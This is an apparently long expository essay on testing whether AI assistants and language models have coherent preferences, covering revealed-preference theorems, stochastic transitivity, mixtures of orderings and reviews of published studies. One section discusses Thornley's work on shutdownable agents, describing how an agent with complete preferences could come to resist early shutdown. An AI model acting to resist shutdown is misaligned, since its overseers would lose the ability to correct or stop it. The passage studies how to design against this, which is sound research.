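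To see how much the context assumption matters, suppose the assistant chooses between each pair of four jobs in both roles. Four jobs give six pairs, so it makes 12 choices, which can come out in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Within one role, the six choices can form 2⁶ = 64 patterns, and 24 of these match an ordering of the jobs, one for each of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 possible orderings.

| What the tester assumes | Patterns that pass | Share of all patterns |
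|---|---|---|
| The same ordering in both roles | 24 | 0.6% |
| One ordering for each role | 24 × 24 = 576 | 14.1% |
| No restriction | 4,096 | 100% |

An assistant that tossed a coin for each choice would pass about one time in seven if its preferences are allowed to differ between roles, and less than one time in a hundred if they are not. Allowing two orderings weakens the test, but it still excludes 3,520 patterns of choices.

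The test excludes no pattern of answers if the tester divides the contexts further in the wrong way. Suppose that in each role, the assistant compared A with B, B with C, and C with D in the morning, and A with C, A with D, and B with D in the afternoon. After seeing its answers, the tester decides that morning and afternoon are different contexts. Three comparisons can form a cycle only if they cover every pair among three jobs, and neither set does. Any answers within a single morning or afternoon set therefore fit some ordering. With four contexts instead of two, all 4,096 patterns pass.

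A new context does not weaken the test if it comes with a full set of six new choices. With a third role, only about 5 percent of the possible patterns would pass, because the assistant would have to be consistent in that role too.

### How many orderings make the account trivial?

So far, the tester has known which ordering should govern each choice. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies the case where nothing specifies this in advance. There, a collection of orderings explains an agent's choices if, for every set of options offered, at least one ordering ranks the chosen option first.

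With as many orderings as options, this explains everything. We can give each of the four jobs an ordering in which it comes first, and whatever the assistant picks, we cite the ordering with that job at the top. Kalai and colleagues prove that one fewer is always enough. For example, suppose the assistant doesn't pick D when all four jobs are available. Take three orderings:

- A first and D second
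- B first and D second
- C first and D second

If the assistant picks A, B or C from any menu, the ordering that starts with that job explains the choice. If it picks D, at least one other job must be missing from the menu, and the ordering that starts with a missing job ranks D above the other jobs on the menu. So three orderings explain every possible way of choosing from menus of these four jobs.

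When menus can be of any size, allowing an agent fewer than N − 1 orderings of N options excludes some behavior. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of possible choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 orderings approaches zero as N grows. If three orderings explain someone's choices from every possible menu drawn from 50 dishes, we have learned something about that person.

Two orderings, however, can always explain choices between pairs. Any ordering and its reverse will do, because whichever of two jobs the assistant picks, one of the orderings ranks it higher. In the assistant's original cycle, the choices of A over B and B over C fit the ordering A, B, C, and the choice of C over A fits C, B, A. The table's count of 576 patterns therefore holds only if the tester knows the role in which the assistant made each choice. If the tester may decide afterward which ordering the assistant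 was using, all 4,096 patterns fit two orderings.

The number of orderings isn't always a good measure of an explanation's simplicity. Some restaurant customers always order the second-cheapest wine. Explaining a habit of taking the second-best among N options by this method requires log₂ N orderings, rounded up, which is three for eight wines and six for 64. A better explanation is that the customer thinks the cheapest wine is undrinkable. Kalai and colleagues agree that when we know of such a motive, we should add it to the description of the options.

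They contrast this with a diner who chooses chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs, perhaps because frog's legs suggest a good kitchen. Two preference orderings explain the diner's choices, and which one applies depends simply on whether the menu has frog's legs. A tester who allows the assistant two orderings should have to state the rule for when each applies before collecting its choices.

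### Letting the assistant choose its role

If we label every outcome with the assistant's role, each of the 576 patterns fits a single utility function. The four jobs become eight outcomes, such as debugging(tutor) and debugging(coder). We can assign utilities of 8, 7, 6 and 5 to the tutor's jobs, from most to least preferred, and 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the coder's jobs in the same way. The assistant never chooses between a tutor's job and a coder's job, so none of its 12 choices can contradict this arrangement. There are 70 ways to merge the two orderings of four jobs into one ordering of eight outcomes, and the assistant's choices fit all of them equally well.

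To exclude any of these, the tester has to offer linking choices, which are choices between options from different roles. For example, the assistant may either translate as a tutor or debug as a coder. With four jobs in each role, there are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs and 65,536 possible patterns of answers. Once we know the tutor's and the coder's orderings, only 70 of these patterns fit a single ranking of the eight outcomes.

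Two linking choices can be enough to reveal a contradiction. The assistant already prefers translating to debugging as a tutor and debugging to translating as a coder. Suppose that it would also rather debug as a tutor than as a coder, but would rather translate as a coder than as a tutor. Then

translating(tutor) ≻ debugging(tutor) ≻ debugging(coder) ≻ translating(coder) ≻ translating(tutor).

An assistant translating as a tutor would pay one cent to translate as a coder instead, a second to debug as a coder, a third to debug as a tutor, and a fourth to return to translating as a tutor. Labelling the outcomes by role doesn't prevent this money pump.

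Standard models of framing leave out such choices because they take the frame as given. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* contrasts these models with one in which the decision process itself determines the frame. A test with linking choices similarly lets the assistant choose its role.

The tester should offer each role together with a job, because if the assistant picked the job later, its choice of role would depend on which job it expected to pick. The tools, the user and the deadline should be the same in both roles; otherwise the assistant may choose a role for its better working conditions. The assistant should also get the role and job it chooses. Maurice could never actually choose between mountaineering and staying home without cowardice, but a company can easily assign its assistant a role and a job together.

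The assistant also has some role, or none, when it answers. The tester can vary this separately from the role in which it will do the job. For example, while the assistant is a tutor, the tester can ask which job it would rather do in its next conversation, when it will be a coder. The two remaining explanations give different predictions:

| Role when choosing | Role when doing the job | If the assistant cares about its role | If each role activates its own values |
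|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Tutor | Translating | Translating |
| Tutor | Coder | Debugging | Translating |
| Coder | Tutor | Translating | Debugging |
| Coder | Coder | Debugging | Debugging |

An ordinary test collects data only for the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same choices. The middle rows can be used to distinguish the explanations if neither role defers to the other. A tutor that has its own values but respects the coder's wishes would choose debugging for the coder, just as an assistant with one set of values would.

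Even with linking choices, we still need a rule about contexts. If the assistant answers differently as a tutor than as a coder, we can label each outcome by the role in which the assistant made the choice as well as the role in which it will do the job. One utility function then fits both sets of answers, until someone offers a choice between them. Asking the assistant without assigning a role doesn't solve this, because having no role is another context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) found that language models' preferences in a neutral context differed from those they showed while writing news articles or Reddit posts, and weren't an average of them.

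The tester may also have to rely on what the assistant says it would choose. Rubinstein and Salant note that preferences can concern purely hypothetical situations, but a model that has never worked as a coder may answer questions about the role by repeating what people usually say about coders. If the company always assigns the roles, the assistant never faces a linking choice at work. It can have two unrelated orderings without losing money, so a money pump gives it no reason to combine them.

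Evidence from inside a model can help when its choices don't settle whether its preferences differ between contexts. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted separate utilities to the tasks that models chose under different personas. They found that the personas partly share an internal representation of preference, but found no clear sign of a common set of preferences behind all of them.

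### Several orderings within one context

A language model's answers can also conflict when the context stays the same. The model usually generates them partly at random, so asking the same question many times gives a percentage for each option. Researchers often explain the inconsistencies with a random utility model, in which the agent adds random noise to each option's fixed utility before comparing them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether a single ordering with noise is enough to explain a model's answers, and proposes that they may come from a mixture of several orderings.

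The researchers tested seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four datasets. The questions were which joke is funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city has more inhabitants and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers used four versions of the prompt, presented each pair in both orders and labelled the items with random letters.

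Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Write p(A, B) for the probability that the model picks A over B. If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then

p(A, C) ≥ the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C).

For example, if a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. If it does so only 60 percent of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues average the shortfalls over all groups of three items. They compare this average with 1,000 simulated datasets in which the chance of picking one item over another depends only on the gap between the two items' average win rates.

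In nearly every case, the models' shortfalls were larger than noise around a single ordering would produce. To check that this didn't come from mixing prompts, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and presentation order. The excess remained in all eight for all 27 pairings of model and dataset that they list, and was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Its typical size ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

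This does not rule out every form of noise around a single ordering, because the condition assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item. Suppose the assistant's utilities for A, B and C average 2, 1 and 0, but its utility for A varies with a standard deviation of 3 while the others are constant. It always picks B over C, but picks A over B only about 63 percent of the time and A over C about 75 percent. The shortfall is 0.25, even though the average utilities order the items A, B, C. The simulation also uses average win rates in place of utilities, an approximation that works best when the utilities aren't spread too widely.

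To model several orderings, Chawla and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item i a score θᵢ and assumes that the agent picks i over j with probability

exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

Their version has up to five sets of scores, each with a fixed weight. For each comparison, it draws one set at random according to the weights, then chooses either by tossing a fair coin or by using the formula with that set's scores. They present this as a description of the model's choices and make no claim about how the model produces them.

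An agent whose preference ordering varies between contexts can show cyclic preferences overall, even if each ordering is consistent. If the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally likely, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with orderings in place of voters.

A mixture with fixed weights is more restrictive than the collections that Kalai and colleagues study, because it can't use a different ordering for each pair. Any ordering agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so under a mixture the probabilities of the three choices add up to at most 2. If an assistant picks A over B, B over C and C over A 70 percent of the time each, the sum is 2.1, and no mixture fits. The original assistant, which makes all three choices every time, has a sum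 of 3. So an assistant can still fail the test when several orderings are allowed, as long as the tester asks each question often enough to estimate the probabilities and the weights stay the same from one question to the next.

Chawla and colleagues measure how many orderings a model needs with a number that is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two have equal weight. This number ranged from 1.00 to 4.89 across 28 combinations of model and dataset, and was 1.00 in eight of them. The highest value, for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas, is close to the limit of five, where the method was less reliable on artificial data with known orderings. Four of the 28 fits failed the researchers' checks for a stable answer.

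A model with more orderings can fit a record better just because it has more adjustable numbers. Chawla and colleagues therefore divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the answers in each group after fitting the model to the other four. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as both single-ordering models, one with coin tosses and one without. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations, although the fits had assigned several orderings to most of the AI models there.

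A model's multiple orderings don't necessarily reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41 percent, but 41st in the ordering with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities. They do find recognizable values in the human votes on the moral dilemmas, which they used for comparison. An ordering that favors children and pregnant women has 59 percent of the weight, and one that favors doctors and executives over them has 26 percent. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, which resembles the first, while Gemma 3 12B's orderings match neither.

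The mixture of orderings also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. OLMo 3 7B needed only one ordering for half-lives, yet its typical excess shortfall there was 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the study. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate such a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they infer.

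Their results are still evidence against assuming one ordering with equal noise for every item, even within a single role. Because the inconsistencies remain when the prompt is fixed, labelling outcomes by role or wording can't remove them. To remove them, we would have to label each outcome by the ordering the model was using when it answered, and in this study the only evidence of that ordering is the answers.

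## How much behavior does a coherence test rule out?

Each time a tester splits an outcome or allows another ordering, more patterns of choice pass the test. The test's empirical content is the set of possible behaviors it rules out, and we can calculate the size of this set when the agent chooses between two options at a time.

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the agent has to pick one option from each pair, it can answer in 2^(n(n − 1)/2) ways. Only n! of these match a ranking, one for each possible order of the options.

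| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that match a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 0.00001% |

An assistant that tossed a coin for every pair would therefore pass a test with three jobs three times out of four. Biologists who test animals allow for this. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish choosing among three males, compares its results with the 6 in 8 rate of transitive choices expected by chance. If ten coin-tossing assistants took the three-job test, all ten would pass about 6 percent of the time. A single pass with six jobs is stronger evidence, because a coin-tossing assistant would pass that test only about 2 percent of the time.

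A tester who has asked about every pair needs to check only groups of three for cycles. As *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes, a complete set of pairwise results matches a ranking if and only if no three options form a cycle. With six jobs, that means checking 20 groups. If some pairs are missing, longer cycles can occur without a cycle of three.

Splitting outcomes weakens the test quickly. If the tester uses six jobs but counts debugging as a different outcome for each job the assistant could have had instead, none of the five versions of debugging can be part of a cycle. The share of patterns that pass rises from 2.2 to 11.7 percent, the same as in a test of only the other five jobs. Splitting a second job in the same way raises the share to 37.5 percent, a third to 75 percent, and a fourth to 100 percent.

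### Tests with budgets

Economists usually test choices of quantities, such as how much of each good someone buys at given prices. Suppose the company gives its assistant $84 a week for computing time and database searches. In week 1, an hour of computing costs $3 and a search costs $4. In week 2, the hour costs $4 and the search costs $3. The assistant buys the following:

| Purchase | Hours | Searches | Cost at week 1 prices | Cost at week 2 prices |
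|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4 | 18 | $84 | $70 |
| Week 2 | 18 | 4 | $70 | $84 |

In week 1, the assistant could have bought the week 2 bundle and spent the remaining $14 on more of both goods. If more is better, it must strictly prefer the week 1 bundle. By the same reasoning, its week 2 purchase means it strictly prefers the week 2 bundle. No utility function that increases with both quantities fits both purchases.

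The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this check to any number of purchases. A bundle x is directly revealed preferred to y if the agent bought x when y cost no more. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the agent never bought y when x was strictly cheaper.

GARP is the condition in Afriat's 1967 theorem: a finite record satisfies it if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with every quantity fits all the purchases. It is also equivalent to finding a number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase i such that, for every pair of purchases,

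Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of bundle i at prices j − cost of bundle j at prices j).

Uᵢ is the utility of bundle i, and λⱼ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth to the agent at purchase j. For the assistant, the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 14λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 14λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −14(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

The theorem works in both directions, so if an agent passes, no other test of the same purchases can show that it isn't maximizing utility. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) gives this as a reason to use such theorems to evaluate and train language models. He also suggests measuring how badly an agent fails. One such measure, the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest fraction e at which the contradictions disappear when a bundle counts as affordable only if it costs at most e times the budget. Each bundle the assistant rejected cost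 70/84 of the budget, so the assistant's index is about 0.83, compared with 1 for an agent that satisfies GARP.

### Comparing a pass with chance

The assistant's two purchases contradict each other, but most pairs of purchases on these budgets wouldn't. A contradiction requires more than 12 searches in week 1 and more than 12 hours in week 2. If the assistant divides its money at random, each of these happens with probability 3/7, so both happen with probability 9/49. The other 40/49 of possible behavior, about 82 percent, passes the test. Crawford and Tian (2026) illustrate the problem in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* with two budgets on which the same share passes. When they add a third good, that share rises to about 95 percent.

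*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the use of random choice as a benchmark to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines. In 1987, Stephen Bronars calculated how often such consumers would fail a test, a figure now called Bronars power. The assistant's two budgets give a Bronars power of 18 percent, and adding more budgets can raise it a great deal. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with budgets on which 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers failed.

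Reinhard Selten proposed subtracting the share of possible behavior that a theory allows from the share of observed behavior that it gets right:

predictive success = pass rate − share of possible behavior that passes.

Suppose 90 percent of a group of assistants pass a test with three jobs, and 60 percent pass one with six. Subtracting the share of possible behaviors that pass each test gives scores of 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 and 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, so the theory does better on the six-job test despite the lower pass rate. If outcomes can be split without limit, all assistants and all possible behaviors pass, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to household data and found that it could radically change how well the theory of consumer choice seems to perform.

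A test can have high power against random choice and still pass an agent with a simple habit. An assistant that always spends half its money on each of two goods satisfies GARP on any set of budgets, because its purchases maximize the product of the two quantities. An assistant that always picks the job listed first produces a perfectly consistent ranking if every question lists the jobs in alphabetical order. A tester should therefore also calculate whether a language model's likely habits would pass. Chen and colleagues supplemented their uniform random choosers with simulations based on their subjects' actual choices.

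### Why goods and budgets restrict the outcomes

A test with budgets avoids the vacuity objection because its outcomes are quantities of listed goods. They don't include the week, the prices or the bundles that the agent turned down. The test also assumes that the agent has the same utility function each week and that more is better.

Dropping any one of these assumptions makes the assistant's purchases consistent. If computing and searches in week 1 are different goods from computing and searches in week 2, neither week's bundle was on sale in the other week, so the two choices can't conflict. If the assistant may enjoy buying whatever is expensive, a utility function that depends on prices fits its purchases. If it may be indifferent to both goods, a constant utility function fits them too.

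Splitting goods more moderately has a similar effect. Crawford and Tian prove that with a fixed number of budgets, the share of behavior that passes approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying. To contradict itself, an agent must at least once concentrate its spending on goods that were cheaper at the time of another purchase. An agent that spreads its money at random over many goods rarely does so.

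In simulations based on the variation in real grocery prices, more than 90 percent of behavior passes the test with ten budgets and nine goods. With 50 budgets, the share still reaches 95 percent at 20 goods, so adding budgets rules out less behavior than one might expect.

Putting goods into groups rules out more behavior. With 24 goods and ten budgets, 99.96 percent of behavior passes. If the goods fall into six groups of four, and the agent's preferences within each group don't depend on what it buys from the others, at most 7 percent passes. If the agent's total utility is also the sum of the groups' utilities, the share falls to 0.5 percent. The tester has to justify these assumptions, since an assistant whose need for computing depends on how many searches it runs could reasonably violate them.

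### Ties and mistakes

If the tester lets an agent break ties in any way, every pattern of choices passes unless the tester assumes that some options differ in value, as *Coherence of Caches and Agents* does. Under that assumption, a pattern fails only if chains of choices lead from every job to every other, as with policies that aim at a final state.

If the agent must instead choose at random between equally good options, every cycle fails the test. But the tester has to repeat each question, because a single answer could be chance. A fair coin would produce ten choices of A in a row only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Even with repetition, the rule can mislead when the agent is a language model set to always give its most likely answer, because it will choose the same job every time even if the two answers are almost equally likely.

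Testers sometimes forgive a few answers as mistakes. With three or four jobs, changing one answer is enough to turn any pattern into a ranking, so forgiving one mistake leaves nothing for the test to exclude. The table gives the share of patterns that pass under each rule:

| Jobs | Strict ranking required | Any choice at ties, but not all jobs tied | Strict ranking with one mistake forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
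| 3 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 11.7% | 46.9% | 58.6% |
| 6 | 2.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |

*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people make their decisions separately or together, reports how often random choices pass its tests. In one test, they pass 9.1 percent of the time if no errors are allowed, 25.6 percent with one error allowed and 40.5 percent with two. When the study combines its tests for separate decision-making, these pass rates fall to 0.05, 0.4 and 1.4 percent.

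Counting cycles doesn't reliably measure how close an agent is to having a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who prefers larger numbers among the integers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle of three numbers, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100 such cycles. In both cases, changing one answer restores the ranking.

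### Options that the agent doesn't rank

Suppose the assistant sometimes picks debugging over translating and sometimes the reverse. The tester then adds a better dictionary to the translating job, and the assistant always prefers translating with the dictionary to translating without it. If it was indifferent between debugging and plain translating, it should now always prefer translating with the dictionary to debugging. But its choice may still vary. In that case, no utility function can represent its preferences, because the function would have to give debugging the same value as both versions of translating while giving one version a higher value than the other. The assistant's preferences violate completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options.

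In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines incomplete preferences in a way that testers can use. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if its choice between them would vary. Each pair of jobs then has three possible results, so three jobs give 27 patterns. Of these, 13 fit a utility function that may assign equal values to different jobs, and another six fit preferences that are transitive but incomplete. With four jobs, 75 of 729 patterns fit a utility function, and 219 fit transitive preferences that may be incomplete. Allowing incompleteness therefore weakens the test, but the test still rules out some patterns as long as the agent has to vary its choices wherever it lacks a preference.

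A money pump is supposed to show that incomplete preferences are a defect. The assistant starts with the translating job and the dictionary. The manager offers to replace that job with debugging, and then to replace debugging with translating without the dictionary. The assistant has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and lose a dictionary it could have kept.

Thornley answers that the assistant's preferences don't force it to accept both. It can follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the dictionary for debugging, it keeps debugging, which doesn't go against any of its preferences. More generally, the assistant can follow this rule without acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. It enters a later choice only if something available there is no worse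 than what it is giving up, and it can then choose that. Thornley concludes that an agent can avoid dominated choices, those that leave it worse off than another available course of action, without maximizing expected utility.

Johan Gustafsson, whose money pumps appeared earlier, objects to making choices depend on the past in this way. Once the assistant has the debugging job, it faces the same choice between debugging and plain translating whether or not it once had the dictionary. If it is willing to swap in one case, he sees no rational basis for refusing in the other. Thornley replies that when we design an agent, it matters only whether the agent can make a plan and stick to it. This is a good answer to the prediction that advanced AI will complete its preferences to avoid losses, but it leaves open whether the plan is rational. A coherence test would also have to record what the assistant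 had turned down, since its willingness to accept plain translating depends on those earlier choices.

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being shut down. He proposes training them to have preferences only between histories in which shutdown comes at the same time. An agent that wants paperclips would always choose 100 paperclips over 50 if the shutdown time were the same. But it would sometimes choose 100 with an early shutdown over 1,000 with a late one, and sometimes the reverse.

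Complete preferences make this kind of neutrality fragile. If an agent is indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, the smallest improvement to the longer history can give it a reason to resist early shutdown. Thornley proves that his condition, together with some others, leads an agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. Such an agent wouldn't give up anything to delay its shutdown. His training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length, and prevents it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. He and his coauthors found that the method worked well for simple agents.

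Thornley's agent would fail a coherence test that required completeness and covered histories of all lengths, but it could pass a test limited to histories of a single length.

### Noise

An agent's choices can also vary because of noise. A random utility model, which adds noise to fixed utilities u, implies strong stochastic transitivity if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The probability of choosing A over B then depends only on u(A) − u(B) and never falls as that gap grows. If A is worth more than B, and B more than C, the gap between A and C is the largest of the three, so the agent should choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C.

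Suppose an agent picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 70 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 90 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, which assumes a particular distribution of noise, requires 98.8 percent, because the odds of 9 to 1 at each step multiply to 81 to 1.

Researchers also use weaker conditions, which *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies to a worm's choices among odors. If each of the three probabilities is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, we can calculate how much each condition allows:

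| Condition | If p(A, B) and p(B, C) are at least 1/2, p(A, C) must be at least | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity | the larger of the two | 25% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | the smaller of the two | 50% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 1/2 | 75% |

The agent with 90, 90 and 70 percent satisfies only the weak condition.

An agent that tosses a fair coin satisfies all three, because each of its probabilities is exactly 1/2. Repeating the questions doesn't prevent this, though it can reveal that the agent has no clear preferences. With 100 repetitions, chance typically moves the observed percentage by about 5 points, so the tester can't confidently distinguish a 55 percent preference from a coin toss. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) concludes that transitivity holds only if the data rule out a violation.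 In its simulations, the test generally succeeds more often with more repetitions and with probabilities further from 50 percent.

### Preferences that change between questions

A mixture of three orderings can produce a cycle in which the agent makes each choice two thirds of the time, which violates even weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a student, Jim, who lets his adviser choose between two of three meeting places at a time. Her choices form such a cycle, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place closest to her classroom.

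Such mixtures still exclude some behavior, since the probabilities around any cycle of three can't add up to more than 2. Another adviser in the example chooses like the agent with 90, 90 and 70 percent. He picks C over A 30 percent of the time, so his probabilities add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. To fit a mixture, he would have to pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. With three options, two thirds of all combinations of probabilities meet this condition. Jim's adviser passes it but fails weak stochastic transitivity, and the other adviser does the reverse, so neither condition is a stricter version of the other.

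Real cycles can also produce the same proportions. Suppose an assistant answers all three questions in every session. In two thirds of the sessions it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the rest it makes the opposite choices. Its overall percentages match those of Jim's adviser, but its answers form a cycle in every session. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) questions the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues, which assumes that a person draws a preference at random for each choice. A tester who expects preferences to last for a whole session should check each session's answers for cycles instead of only comparing averages.

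Randomness can also make this condition easier to satisfy. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) found that language models satisfied it slightly more often at higher temperature, which makes their output more random. They attribute this to probabilities moving toward 50 percent, not to more coherent preferences.

### What a test report should state

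For a pass to mean something, the report has to give enough detail for a reader to work out what would have failed. For a test of the assistant with six jobs, it might state:

- Outcomes: debugging counts as the same outcome whatever the alternative, the time of day and the wording of the question.
- Context: the assistant answered every question as a coder. Andrews recommends testing one role at a time, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree.
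- Questions: the assistant compared all 15 pairs 20 times each, in several wordings and with each job listed first half the time. Reversals between wordings count against it, as Andrews also recommends.
- Preferences: the assistant prefers a job if it picks it at least 16 times out of 20. A coin-tosser would show such a preference in about 1.2 percent of pairs.
- Ties and gaps: the assistant may lack a preference between two jobs, but the report lists every such pair and says whether a small improvement to one job changed the result.
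- Mistakes and changes: the tester forgives no reversed preferences and assumes that preferences stay the same throughout the test.
- Benchmarks: the report gives the pass rates of random choosers and of an agent that always picks the first job listed, under the same rules.

If the assistant shows a clear preference in all 15 pairs, only 720 of the 32,768 possible patterns pass the test. The tester should decide what counts as the same outcome before seeing the answers, because afterward treating debugging as a different outcome for each alternative it is paired with would raise the number of passing patterns to 3,840.

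## What have coherence tests of language models assumed and found?

Researchers who publish coherence tests of language models seldom list their assumptions this fully, but readers can usually infer them from the questions and the scoring. Several of the verdicts would have been different if the researchers had described the outcomes another way.

### Ranking five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, each about a sentence long. In some, the model gets something ("You receive a kayak") or spends three hours making an infographic on the history of mathematics. In others, the world changes, such as when global poverty falls by 10 percent or an asteroid devastates the Earth. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of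 the two options and combined all the answers into one percentage per pair. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, mostly pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few questions.

Most of the texts give no date and few details. The kayak could arrive today or in ten years, so each model has to fill in the rest. The study assumes that a model fills in the same details whatever the other option is. If a model treats the kayak as part of a holiday when the alternative is a horse, and as something to sell when the alternative is $10, then the kayak is two outcomes, like Maurice's two ways of staying home.

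To turn the percentages into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a random utility model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and assumes that the agent prefers x to y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y), so the model can't fit a cycle in which the agent makes each choice more than half the time. Because each outcome has its own variance, it can fit some violations of strong stochastic transitivity.

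Mazeika and colleagues drew groups of three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, but the rate was below 1 percent for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The researchers conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

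The list of outcomes makes cycles fairly easy to avoid. A random group might contain the asteroid, $500,000 and the kayak, and almost any stable set of values would put the asteroid last. Groups of similar outcomes, such as the jokes and moral dilemmas that Chawla and colleagues used, are harder to rank consistently.

In other experiments in the study, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes in larger models. When the models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest ones chose their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

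One experiment tested whether models value a starting state by the endings it is likely to lead to. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to a good or a bad ending. Suppose the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, and the first starting state leads to the good ending 70 percent of the time and the second 20 percent of the time. An agent that cares only about endings should value the starting states at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used implausible probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The models may therefore have relied on their general sense of cause and effect instead of the stated numbers. An agent that valued hard work for its own sake would have failed this test, although its preferences could fit a utility function that includes rewards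 before the ending.

In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum m after n months is worth m / (1 + kn) for some constant k. With k = 0.1, an agent takes $1,000 now over $1,080 in a month, because the latter is worth only $982 now. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because they are worth $470 and $455 now, and a year later it will want to switch. The agent has then reversed its preference between the same two outcomes if an outcome is a sum on a particular date. But if an outcome is a sum after a particular delay, the two choices concern different outcomes and don't conflict. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the $1,000 immediately, so their questions couldn't reveal such a reversal. They also excluded models without a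 consistent discount curve from the main analysis.

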